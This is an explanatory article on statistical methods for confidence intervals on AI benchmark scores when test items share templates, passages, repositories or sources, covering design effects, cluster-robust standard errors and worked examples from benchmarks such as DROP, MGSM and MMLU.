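# Confidence intervals for AI benchmark scores when test items share prompts, templates or sources

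## What a benchmark score estimates and why related items add uncertainty

An AI benchmark is a set of test cases, or items, that measure an AI model's ability at something such as solving school mathematics, repairing software or refusing dangerous requests. Each item receives a score, in the simplest case 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the benchmark score is the average over all items. A model that succeeds on 60 of 100 items scores 60%. This score depends partly on chance, since other items of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, and a second run on the same items might too. A confidence interval is a range around the score that shows how far chance could plausibly have moved it.

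The usual formula for the interval assumes unrelated items, but many benchmarks contain related ones. Their builders fill one template with different names and numbers, ask several questions about one passage, word the same request in many ways, or take hundreds of tasks from a dozen code repositories. A model that fails on one variant of a template will tend to fail on the others, so ten variants carry less information than ten unrelated problems, and the usual interval is too narrow. The same problem arises in economics with workers in one industry, and in medical research with patients of one practice. A common remedy is the cluster-robust standard error, which allows any correlation within a group but needs many groups that are unrelated to one another. *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) reports that it is not unusual for the corrected standard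 error to be several times the uncorrected one.

### Standard error, interval and coverage

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation that the score would have if someone could repeat the whole evaluation many times. Take n unrelated items and let p be the probability of success on an item picked at random. The variance of a single 0/1 score is p(1 − p). Averaging n unrelated scores divides the variance by n, which gives

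independent-items standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

with the observed score standing in for the unknown p. For 60% on 100 items this is √(0.24 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, because the average of many unrelated scores is approximately normal and a normal distribution has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The interval here runs from 50.4% to 69.6%.

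The 95% figure describes the procedure, not this particular interval. Coverage is the share of repeated samples whose intervals contain the target value, and a sound 95% method should have coverage of about 0.95. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measures coverage by simulation, fixing a true success rate, drawing many samples, computing an interval from each and counting how many intervals contain the true rate.

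Even when items are unrelated, the textbook interval can contain the true score less often than it should. With fewer than 50 items and high success rates, Anglin found that its coverage was often below 0.90 and in some cases 0.60 or lower. The Wilson interval, whose centre is somewhat closer to 50% than the observed score is, did much better. Adding items fixes this problem, but it does not fix the one caused by related items if the new items belong to existing families.

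### Two targets

The coverage of a confidence interval depends on the quantity being estimated, and a benchmark score can estimate two different ones. The first is the model's average probability of success on the exact items in the benchmark. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this "benchmark accuracy". The second, which the report calls "generalized accuracy", is the model's accuracy over the wider population of items that the builders could equally well have included. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats the questions as draws from an unseen "super-population".

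Estimates of these targets have two sources of error. The first is randomness in the model's answers. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not remove the variation entirely. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) cites earlier work that found differences between runs even at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. The second source is the choice of items, since a different draw from the population might have been easier or harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first source prediction noise and the second data noise. Their variances add up to the total variance.

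Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of success on half of 100 items and a 30% chance on the other half, so that its expected score is 60%. The randomness of its answers contributes an average variance of (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15 per item, and the success probabilities vary around 0.6 with a variance of 0.09. For accuracy on exactly these items, only the 0.15 counts, and the standard error is √(0.15 / 100), or 3.9 points. For accuracy on the wider population of items, both variances count. They sum to 0.24, which equals p(1 − p), and the standard error is 4.9 points. The independent-items formula therefore suits the wider population but gives too wide an interval for the fixed set. If the evaluator averages ten answers per item, the 0.15 shrinks to 0.015. The standard error then drops to 1.2 points for the fixed set but only to 3.2 for the wider population, because repeated answers don't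 reduce the variance between items.

The right target depends on how the result will be used. For programs that classify text, Anglin asks whether anyone will apply the classifier to texts beyond those that supplied the labelled sample. If not, the available texts are the whole population. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* targets accuracy on a fixed bank of questions, which is reasonable for an evaluator who wants to reproduce a known benchmark's score at lower cost. Anyone who reads a score as evidence of mathematical skill, or of safe behaviour in general, is drawing a conclusion about the wider population.

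Similarity among items adds uncertainty only when the target is the wider population. A fixed set involves no sampling of items, so their similarity adds no uncertainty, and the randomness in one answer is normally independent of the randomness in the next. (An exception arises when the model answers several questions in one conversation and an early mistake affects later answers.) Builders who write 10 templates and fill each one ten times have drawn 10 templates from the wider population, not 100 separate items. If they had thought of other templates, the scores would have changed together in blocks of ten. Everything that follows concerns the wider population.

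### Clusters, nested and crossed

A cluster is a group of items whose scores may be correlated because the items share something, such as a template, passage, repository or topic. A clustering dimension is one way of sorting all the items of a benchmark into clusters, and most benchmarks have several. For example, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated the 6,690 questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, a multiple-choice test on industrial maintenance, from 118 rules that experts had written for 16 types of equipment. They took the wording of each question from a pool of ten prompts.

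Two dimensions are nested if every cluster of one lies inside a single cluster of the other. In DiagnosticIQ, rules are nested in equipment types because each rule belongs to one type of equipment. Two dimensions are crossed if they overlap but neither is nested in the other. Rules and prompt wordings are crossed because questions from one rule can have different wordings and the same wording recurs under many rules. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) also has both arrangements. It contains 100 templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages. The numbered variants are nested in their templates, and the templates are crossed with the languages.

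When dimensions are nested, a confidence interval only needs to account for the larger clusters, because they contain every pair of related items found in the smaller ones. When dimensions are crossed, two questions may be related through their rule or their wording, so grouping by only one of these misses some related pairs.

### The intraclass correlation

The strength of the resemblance has a standard measure, the intraclass correlation, or rho. It is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same cluster. An equivalent definition starts from variances. Write each score as the overall mean, plus a deviation shared by the whole cluster, plus a deviation of the item's own. Two items from one cluster have only the shared part in common, so their covariance equals the variance between clusters, and

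rho = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters).

If accuracy is 60% and rho is 0.5, the total variance of 0.24 divides into 0.12 between families and 0.12 within them. The families' success rates then have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, as if the model had a success rate of 95% on half of the families and 25% on the rest. The model's chance of success on an item is 80% if it succeeded on another item in the same family and 30% if it failed.

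Values of rho differ greatly between fields and kinds of cluster. In a survey of adults with diabetes from 73 medical practices, Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, computed rho for 112 variables and found a median of 0.0185 and a maximum of 0.288. On a typical variable, then, patients in the same practice were only slightly more alike than patients in different practices. Variants of one mathematics problem are much more alike. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a rho of about 0.74 within the templates of GSM-Symbolic, the English original of the multilingual set. Within the code repositories of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rho was only about 0.03.

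### The design effect

We can calculate how much rho widens an interval from the variance of a sum. Suppose a benchmark has C clusters of m items each, so n = Cm, and every score has variance v. The variance of the sum of all scores equals the sum of the n variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between all pairs of different items.

1. The n variances contribute nv.
2. Items from different clusters are uncorrelated and contribute nothing.
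3. Each cluster has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance rho × v. Over C clusters this makes Cm(m − 1) × rho × v, which is n(m − 1) × rho × v.

The variance of the sum is therefore nv[1 + (m − 1)rho]. Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average:

variance of the score = (v / n) × [1 + (m − 1)rho].

The factor v / n is the variance the score would have if the items were unrelated. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, which Anglin traces to 1965 work by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

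The design effect is 1 at rho = 0, where the ordinary formula holds, and m at rho = 1, where the variance becomes v / C, the same as with one item per cluster. Littenberg and MacLean make this point about patients, noting that measuring more than one subject in a cluster brings no advantage if they are all identical. Rho can also be negative. For example, if a benchmark pairs each yes/no question with its negation, a model that always answers yes gets exactly one of each pair right. Rho is then −1, the design effect is 1 − 1 = 0, and the score is 50% whatever questions the builders choose.

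| Items per cluster (m) | rho = 0.03 | rho = 0.1 | rho = 0.5 | rho = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 13.0 | 19.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 50.5 | 75.3 |

As the table shows, even a small rho can greatly increase the variance when clusters are large. Cameron and Miller give an example from labour economics, using the earnings of 18,946 workers in 49 states. Rho within states was only 0.032, but with an average of 387 workers per state, the variance of an estimated state-level effect was 13.3 times the default figure.

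For the same average cluster size, the design effect is larger when cluster sizes vary. To account for this, Cameron and Miller replace m − 1 with the average cluster size minus 1, plus the variance of the sizes divided by their average. Ten families of 10 items with rho = 0.5 have a design effect of 5.5. Five families of 2 and five of 18 have the same average size, but their size variance is 64, so m − 1 = 9 is replaced with 9 + 64/10 = 15.4 and the design effect rises to 8.7.

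### A worked example

In the earlier example, a model scores 60% on 100 items. If those items come in 10 families of 10 with rho = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The standard error rises from 4.9 points to 4.9 × √5.5 = 11.5 points, and the 95% interval widens from 50.4%–69.6% to about 37%–83%. The wider interval is still slightly too narrow, because 1.96 is too small a multiplier when there are only ten families.

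An evaluator who overlooked the families would report an interval of plus or minus 9.6 points for a score whose true standard deviation is 11.5 points. If the score is normally distributed, an interval of that width contains the target about 60% of the time. This coverage can be even lower with real answers. Qiu measured 51% coverage with 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 10 templates, compared with 99% when each problem had its own template.

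Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated items that would yield the same standard error. Here it is 100 / 5.5, or about 18. Adding variants to the same families barely increases it. With 100 items in each family, the benchmark would have 1,000 items but an effective size of only 19.8. No number of variants could raise the effective size above C / rho = 20. The effect is extreme in DiagnosticIQ, where De Silva and colleagues put the effective size of the 6,690 questions at about 130, barely more than the number of rules. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, the standard error for one model in one language is 2.29 points with 100 templates, and halving it would take 400 templates.

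The effective sample size reproduces the variance of a score but not its whole distribution, and the difference is noticeable when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses safety tests in which a model produces no harmful output on prompts drawn from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. If a model has a true harm rate of 1% and is tested on 100 unrelated prompts, the probability of seeing no harmful output is 37%. If the prompts instead come from 10 families, again with rho = 0.5, putting the effective size of 18 into the same formula gives 83%. A beta-binomial model, which draws each family's harm rate from a beta distribution, gives 75%. Ignoring the families causes a much larger error than using the effective size, but Kaur still advises against computing an exact binomial interval from the effective size and prefers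 a method that models the dependence directly. Anglin obtained good coverage by putting the effective size into the Wilson formula, with a further correction for the number of clusters, in simulations with a success rate of 90% and a rho of about 0.1. Using the effective size this way seems safe enough for similar scores, but doubtful when there are no observed failures.

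## Choosing the groups to cluster on

Clustered intervals can be computed for any grouping of the items, and the output doesn't show whether the grouping is wrong. An evaluator therefore has to choose the groups before computing anything, preferably before seeing any scores. In economics, according to *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023), theoretical work almost always assumes the groups are known, and researchers who have to find them rely on rules of thumb, intuition or referees' suggestions. Evaluators of AI models have an advantage because the benchmark's builders can often say where each item came from.

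### Labelling the items

The evaluator should start by making a table with one row per item and one column for each thing that items might share, such as a passage, seed question, template, prompt wording, language, repository or topic. Extra columns do no harm, and the information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

Cluster labels should come from the benchmark builders' records, not from item names. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report making this mistake in *JudgeSense*, which presents a set of 880 items for testing whether language models that grade other models' output give the same verdict when someone rewords the instructions. According to a field in the dataset, the 250 items on factual accuracy came from 125 source questions and the 130 on human preference came from 68. In an earlier analysis, the team had read the clusters off the item names and concluded that no two items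 within either task shared a source. The intervals they published as source-level for these two tasks were therefore item-level. Their script now stops with an error when it can't read an item's source record.

If there are no records of where the items came from, text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) can suggest which items belong together, but these groups are only guesses about a common origin.

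### How real benchmarks group their items

DROP tests reading comprehension with questions that often require counting or arithmetic. Its test set has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, or about 16 per passage. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so the passage is the natural cluster.

GSM-Symbolic turns 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into templates and generates 50 variants of each. It also includes harder versions, made by adding clauses to the same templates. An evaluator who pools the versions has to give all questions derived from the same GSM8K problem the same cluster label, even if they are in different files.

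The 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python repositories, with 231 from Django and only one from Flask. Qiu's estimate of rho within these repositories is only about 0.03. If each repository supplied the same number of tasks, the design effect would be 2.2. The actual sizes raise it to about 4.8, which makes the standard error more than twice what it would be if the tasks were independent.

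MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems that translators put into ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items. Every problem appears in every language, so problems and languages are crossed. A model's scores on two items may be similar because the items pose the same problem or because they share a language in which the model is weak, such as Telugu.

Safety benchmarks often have a similar structure. SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, has 440 basic requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. It also includes 20 rewrites of each request, such as slang, misspellings, appeals to authority, ciphers and translations, for another 8,800 prompts. A model that refuses a request in plain English will tend to refuse it in slang too, and a cipher that the model cannot decode affects the results for all 440 requests. AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful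 tasks with several steps, has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories of harm. Each task comes in four versions, with a more or less detailed prompt and with or without a hint, for a total of 440. In both benchmarks, the requests are nested in categories of harm and crossed with the ways of presenting them.

### Rules for nested and crossed dimensions

When dimensions are nested, the evaluator should cluster at the highest level that the builders sampled. DROP's questions are nested in passages, so the passage is the cluster. If the builders took several passages from one article, the article would be a better choice. SORRY-Bench's requests are nested in categories of harm, but the builders wrote those categories as a taxonomy meant to cover the field, then collected requests for each one. Because the categories are not a sample from a larger set, the request is the highest sampled level.

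When dimensions are crossed, the evaluator should consider both. Joining the two labels into one, such as "problem 17, Swahili", clusters items by the intersection of the dimensions, which gives smaller clusters than either dimension alone. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to empirical practice, warns that clustering by the intersection and two-way clustering rest on radically different assumptions. In MGSM, every combined label would belong to a single item, so the calculation would return roughly the independent-items standard error.

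Considering both dimensions does not always mean clustering on both. That depends on whether each of them is fixed or sampled.

### Fixed and sampled dimensions

A dimension is fixed if a new version of the benchmark, built from scratch for the same purpose, would keep the same categories, and sampled if the categories would be different. Only sampled dimensions need clustering, because a standard error describes how much the score would vary from one version to the next.

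MGSM's problems are sampled by this test, since a new version would contain 250 other problems. Its languages are fixed if the aim is to measure performance in those ten. The model's weakness in Telugu would lower the score of every version by about the same amount, so it adds nothing to the variation between versions. The evaluator should cluster on the 250 problems, which amounts to treating each problem's average over the ten languages as one observation. If the aim is to draw conclusions about languages that MGSM lacks, the ten languages are a small sample that the builders chose for diversity and not at random. The evaluator would then have to cluster on both problems and languages, with only ten language clusters.

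MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. A new version would presumably have new questions on the same subjects, which makes the subjects fixed. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, supports this reading because it merged the 57 subjects into 14 broader ones instead of drawing a new set.

The choice has a large effect on the interval. Assume for simplicity that all subjects have the same number of questions, about 246. If the subjects are sampled, the variance of the score is (v / n) × [1 + (m − 1)rho], as before. If they are fixed, only the variance within subjects counts, and the variance of the score is (v / n) × (1 − rho). Take an accuracy of 70% and a rho of 0.05:

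| Treatment of the 57 subjects | Factor applied to v / n | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (independent items) | 1 | 0.39 points |
| Fixed | 0.95 | 0.38 points |
| Sampled | 13.3 | 1.41 points |

With fixed subjects the independent-items formula is slightly too cautious. With sampled subjects it is too small by a factor of more than three.

Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, also find that the uncertainty of an MMLU score depends on what is being estimated. When they assess how reliable the score is, they let the subjects vary because a model that does well in mathematics will probably do well in physics. When they assess how closely a random subset of questions reproduces the full score, they need no allowance for subjects, because the shared variation affects the subset and the full set equally and cancels.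 Their reason for letting subjects vary is only partly convincing, since similarity between mathematics and physics matters for a claim about knowledge in general but not for one about these 57 subjects.

Prompt wordings are harder to classify. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the five instruction templates for each of their tasks as fixed, so they limit their conclusions to those templates. This is sound, although another team would probably write different ones. The 20 rewritings in SORRY-Bench raise the same choice. An evaluator who reports a separate refusal rate for each rewriting can treat them as fixed, but one who presents the average as resistance to rewording in general should cluster on rewritings as well as requests.

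The following table applies these rules to the benchmarks above.

| Benchmark | Structure | Usually fixed | Cluster on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 588 passages with about 16 questions each | – | Passage |
| GSM-Symbolic | 100 seed problems with 50 variants each | – | Seed problem |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks from 12 repositories | – | Repository |
| MGSM | 250 problems × 10 languages | Language | Problem |
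| MMLU | 14,042 questions in 57 subjects | Subject | Shared passage, where there is one |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 requests × 20 rewritings | Category of harm | Request, and rewriting for general claims |
| AgentHarm | 110 tasks × 4 versions | Category of harm, version | Task |

### Why the sampling process decides

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) argue that the need for clustering depends on how the data were sampled and how the treatment was assigned, not only on whether the data are correlated. They studied the effect of a treatment, such as attending college, on an outcome, such as earnings. In their framework, each cluster enters the sample with probability q, and each member of a chosen cluster then enters with probability p. A separate process assigns the treatment.

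Correlation within clusters does not by itself justify clustering the standard errors. Suppose a researcher draws people at random from a whole country to estimate the average income. People in the same region have similar incomes, so a clustered standard error will exceed the ordinary one. The ordinary one is still correct, because every region is open to sampling (q = 1) and another random sample would again draw on all of them. The same holds when an evaluator draws individual questions at random from a large bank to estimate the score on the whole bank. MATH-500, for example, is a random sample of 500 of the 5,000 problems in a mathematics test.

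If q is close to 0, the sample contains only a few of many possible clusters, and the usual clustered standard error is appropriate. Between these extremes, Abadie and colleagues show that the variance is a weighted average:

variance = q × (variance if all clusters are sampled) + (1 − q) × (usual clustered variance).

The value of q is 1 for a fixed dimension and near 0 for one whose clusters are sampled from an unlimited supply. Values in between require a finite-population correction.

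The evaluator cannot determine q from the scores alone. A file with results on 57 subjects looks the same whether those are all the subjects of interest or 57 out of thousands. The evaluator has to learn q from the people who built the benchmark, or set it by stating the target.

Clustering can greatly change the standard error even when it is unnecessary, as an example in the 2017 draft of the paper shows. Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They then sampled 100,000 observations, or 1% of the population, at random and assigned the treatment at random. The ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100, 25 times as large. Over 10,000 repeated samples, the ordinary intervals had accurate coverage and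 the clustered ones were much too wide. A researcher who clustered because it changed the standard error would have discarded most of the information in the sample.

In real data, the appropriate standard error can fall between the ordinary one and the clustered one. For the effect of college on earnings among 2.6 million people in the US census, the ordinary standard error was 0.0012 and the one clustered by state was 0.0269. The method that Abadie and colleagues propose for samples that include most or all clusters gave 0.0035.

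A plain benchmark score involves no treatment, so only the sampling of items matters. Assignment also matters when an evaluator runs an experiment on the items, such as adding a hint to a randomly chosen half of the templates to see whether it helps. All variants of a template then get the same treatment, so the evaluator should cluster on templates even if every item was drawn separately at random. If the hint is instead randomised separately for each item, the assignment gives no reason to cluster. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) recommends clustering at the level of assignment in randomised experiments, and justifying the choice from the design of the sample and the experiment.

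*Cluster-Robust Inference* follows the older approach instead of starting from the sampling process. It treats the data as the result of a random process with shocks common to each cluster, so repeating the study means drawing new shocks. The two approaches agree for families of prompts, because the 100 templates in a benchmark are a tiny part of all the templates someone could write, which makes q practically 0. They disagree about categories that a benchmark covers completely. The sampling approach fits better there, because anyone whose target is the 57 subjects does not want an interval that allows for other subjects.

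A weakness of the sampling approach is that benchmark builders rarely sample at random. The repositories in SWE-bench, for example, are well-known Python projects chosen because they suited the purpose. A clustered interval for SWE-bench therefore describes a hypothetical population of similar repositories, and users have to judge whether their own code belongs to it.

### Sampling and assignment in several dimensions

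*Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (Xu and Yap, 2024) extends the argument to crossed dimensions. A researcher draws clusters in one dimension, then clusters in the other, then units from the intersections. *Design-Based Multi-Way Clustering* (Yap, 2023) gives the example of a study of wages and injury risk that groups workers by industry and occupation. If the study samples both, a worker can appear only if the draw includes both the worker's industry and occupation. A safety benchmark works the same way if its builders combine harmful requests and framings that they picked from many, so a prompt appears only if they picked both its request and its framing.

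Xu and Yap conclude that clustering on one dimension is enough when the sampling, the assignment or both involve only that dimension, or dimensions nested in it. Clustering on two dimensions is necessary in general if the sampling or the assignment is itself two-way, or if sampling follows one dimension and assignment another. In a safety test, for example, an evaluator might draw 200 harmful requests, put each into 20 framings, and add a safety reminder to ten framings chosen at random. The sampling is by request and the assignment is by framing, so the standard error of the reminder's estimated effect needs to be clustered on both.

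In the framework of Abadie and colleagues, the usual one-way clustered variance may be too large, but in large samples it is never too small. Yap shows that the usual two-way variance can be too small unless treatment effects within shared clusters are positively correlated on the whole, an assumption Yap considers reasonable in most applications. A more conservative formula avoids this assumption, but in Yap's simulations it often gave wider intervals than necessary.

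### Why not cluster on everything?

An evaluator might cluster on every available dimension, or on the largest groups, to avoid understating the uncertainty without having to decide which groups matter. Cameron and Miller describe a consensus in favour of bigger clusters, up to the point where there are too few of them (quoted in the 2017 draft by Abadie and colleagues). A related rule is to compute the standard error at each level of clustering and report the largest.

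Unnecessary clustering, however, would widen the interval almost fourfold in the MMLU example, so an evaluator could miss real differences between models or pay for thousands of unneeded items. There is also no natural place to stop adding groups. Multiple-choice questions can share an answer letter, an author or a month of writing, and scores may be somewhat correlated within any of these groups. Abadie and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask why economists cluster by state but not by gender.

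Clustering on large groups can also make an interval too narrow. Using large groups leaves few clusters, and the estimated standard error then tends to be too small. *Cluster-Robust Inference* cites simulations in which clustering at too coarse a level produced some false positives and reduced the power to detect real effects, especially when there were few clusters. An evaluator who clustered DiagnosticIQ by its 16 types of equipment instead of its 118 rules, just to be cautious, would run this risk.

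The objection is right only when the records leave two levels equally plausible and the coarser one still has many clusters. The coarser level is then the better choice, because clustering at too fine a level led to serious errors in the same simulations, and these errors grew as the sample grew with the number of clusters held constant. DROP would be such a case if nobody knew whether some passages came from the same article.

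Statistical tests can compare the standard errors at two nested levels, but their results are not enough to choose between the levels. A test can miss correlation that exists, and an evaluator who then clusters at the finer level will report too narrow an interval. Even a perfect test would show only whether the choice changes the standard error, not whether the benchmark's builders sampled the larger groups.

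### Two checks on real results

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, resampled MMLU both by individual question and by whole subject. They asked whether a company could reach a high rank by privately testing many variants of a model and submitting the best, which depends on how the variants' scores vary together. They trained five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and scored each by the simple average of its MMLU and GSM8K results. When they resampled questions, MMLU contributed a median of 9.0% of the variance of this average, because it has more than ten times as many questions as GSM8K. When they resampled subjects, its share rose to 86.7%. If GSM8K's contribution to the variance stayed the same, the standard error of the MMLU score must have grown about eightfold and that of the average about 2.6-fold. The median correlation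 between two variants' scores rose from 0.46 to 0.92, because a subject that is hard for one variant is hard for the others.

On the real Open LLM Leaderboard, the same change had little effect on the top claim. The standard error of the first-ranked model's lead over its comparator rose from 0.00402 to 0.00414. MMLU is only one of six benchmarks in that ranking, and subtracting one model's score from another's removes much of the difficulty a subject poses for both. The third-ranked model's lead fell from 1.81 standard errors to 1.61, just below the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645, although a resampling test still found it barely significant. Yang and Chen do not claim that the subjects are a random sample of all fields of knowledge. The 9.0% figure applies to a claim about the 57 subjects, and the 86.7% figure applies to a claim about knowledge more broadly.

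Bellibatlu and colleagues found almost no effect when they corrected their clusters. Their measure is the agreement between a model's verdicts under two wordings minus its agreement with itself under the same wording. They recomputed the intervals by resampling source records instead of items:

| JudgeSense task | Items | Source records | Mean effect of rewording | 95% interval, by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
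| Coherence | 250 | 92 documents | −0.179 | −0.191 to −0.167 |
| Factuality | 250 | 125 questions | −0.058 | −0.067 to −0.049 |
| Preference | 130 | 68 questions | −0.052 | −0.066 to −0.040 |
| Relevance | 250 | 50 topics | −0.038 | −0.046 to −0.030 |

No interval widened by more than 0.002, and all still excluded both zero and 0.02, the smallest effect the team considers meaningful. The clusters are small, averaging two to five items, and taking the difference between two verdicts on the same item removes much of what items from one source share. For the relevance task, which has five items per topic, so little widening implies that rho is at most about 0.08.

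Grouping the models had a greater effect than grouping the items. The 25 judge models came from only eight vendors, one of which supplied seven, and models from the same vendor share training data and methods. With the models treated as independent, the effect of rewording exceeded 0.02 on all four tasks. Clustering them by vendor increased the standard errors by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the result then held only for coherence and factuality.

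## Computing an interval with one set of groups

Once every item has a cluster label, computing the standard error takes only simple arithmetic. Xu and Yap attribute the usual one-way estimator to a 1986 paper by Liang and Zeger, and Miller recommended this estimator for language model evaluations in 2024.

### The procedure

1. Compute the benchmark score, which is the mean over all n items.
2. Subtract this mean from the score of each item. The differences are the residuals.
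3. Add up the residuals within each cluster.
4. Square each cluster's sum.
5. Add the squares and divide by n².

The result is the estimated variance of the benchmark score, and its square root is the clustered standard error.

Suppose a reading test has ten passages with four questions each, and a model answers 24 of the 40 questions correctly, or 60%. Each correct answer has a residual of 0.4 and each wrong one −0.6.

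| Correct answers on the passage | Number of passages | Sum of residuals | Square | Square × passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 7.68 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.4 | 1.96 | 3.92 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.4 | 5.76 | 5.76 |

The last column adds up to 18.4. Dividing by 40² gives a variance of 0.0115, so the standard error is 10.7 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points from the independent-items formula.

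Most software also multiplies the variance by a small-sample factor. For a simple mean, the factor in *Cluster-Robust Inference* reduces to C / (C − 1), where C is the number of clusters. This factor raises the standard error in the example to 11.3 points. When all clusters have the same size, the corrected standard error equals the textbook standard error of the mean of the ten passage scores, with each passage treated as a single item.

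To get an interval, the evaluator multiplies the standard error by a value from the t distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of clusters, then adds the result to the score and subtracts it from the score. For ten clusters and a 95% interval, this value is 2.26 instead of the normal distribution's 1.96, and the interval runs from about 34% to 86%. Treating the items as independent would give an interval from 45% to 75%.

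The residuals must be differences from the overall mean. If the evaluator subtracts each cluster's own mean instead, each cluster's residuals add up to zero, so the standard error is zero too. The standard error is also zero if all items are in one cluster, because the residuals of the whole benchmark add up to zero. This is the extreme case of the bias mentioned earlier, where very large clusters can make an interval too narrow.

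### Miller's version of the formula

Miller writes the clustered standard error as a correction to the ordinary one:

clustered variance = independent-items variance + (1 / n²) × (sum of the products of residuals over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster).

This is the same quantity with the squares multiplied out. The square of a cluster's sum equals the square of each residual plus the product of each residual with every other one in the cluster. In the reading test, the squared residuals add up to 9.6 and the products to 8.8, for a total of 18.4. The only difference is that Miller's first term divides the squared residuals by n(n − 1) instead of n². This raises the standard error in the example from 10.7 to 10.8 points, and the change is negligible on a benchmark with thousands of items.

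Miller's version adjusts the variance using pairs of questions in the same cluster, such as two questions on one passage. For each pair, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the mean score. The product is positive and increases the variance if both answers are right or both are wrong, and it is negative and decreases the variance if only one is right. When items in a cluster are no more alike than items in different clusters, the products roughly cancel, leaving the variance for independent items.

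The products also give an estimate of rho. The example has 120 ordered pairs, so the average product is 8.8 / 120 = 0.073. Dividing this by 0.24, the variance of a single score, gives a rho of 0.31. The design effect is then 1 + 3 × 0.31 = 1.92, which is also the ratio of the two sums, 18.4 / 9.6.

### Why the method needs no model of the correlation

The clustered standard error, unlike the design effect formula, does not assume that every pair of items in a cluster has the same correlation. The benchmark's total score is the sum of the cluster totals, so if the clusters are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances. The square of a cluster's summed residuals has an expected value close to the variance of that cluster's total, whatever the pattern of correlation inside the cluster. Each square is a very poor estimate because it uses only one observation, but the errors largely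 average out over many clusters. The method therefore needs many clusters, however many items each of them has.

According to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, the key assumption is that clusters are uncorrelated with one another. This allows some items within a cluster to have more variable scores than others.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, tested the method on simulated classifiers with two patterns of correlation. In one, all items in a cluster were equally correlated. In the other, the correlation weakened as the distance between items grew, as it might for successive measurements of one patient. Each cluster had 100 to 300 items, and the true accuracy was 82%.

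| Pattern within clusters | Number of clusters | Coverage, clustered | Coverage, independent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correlation | 50 | 93.6% | 43.5% |
| Equal correlation | 200 | 95.0% | 44.8% |
| Fading correlation | 50 | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Fading correlation | 200 | 94.9% | 91.9% |

The same formula worked for both patterns and did not require knowing which one applied. Increasing the number of clusters from 50 to 200 barely improved the independent-items interval, because its standard error was still too small by the same factor.

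A mixed-effects model, by contrast, usually uses a single variance to describe the similarity within all clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a model can disagree with Miller's formula when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others do not. Miller's formula still estimates the right variance in that case, but the model's single variance is only an approximation. A large gap between the two results is a sign that the model's assumption of equal similarity is wrong.

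### Clustered standard errors on three benchmarks

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and MGSM are the reading test and the translated mathematics problems described earlier. RACE-H contains reading comprehension questions from school examinations. The last column of the table gives the value of rho found by solving the design effect formula with the average cluster size.

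| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Items per cluster | Clustered SE | Independent-items SE | Ratio | Implied rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10.0 | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

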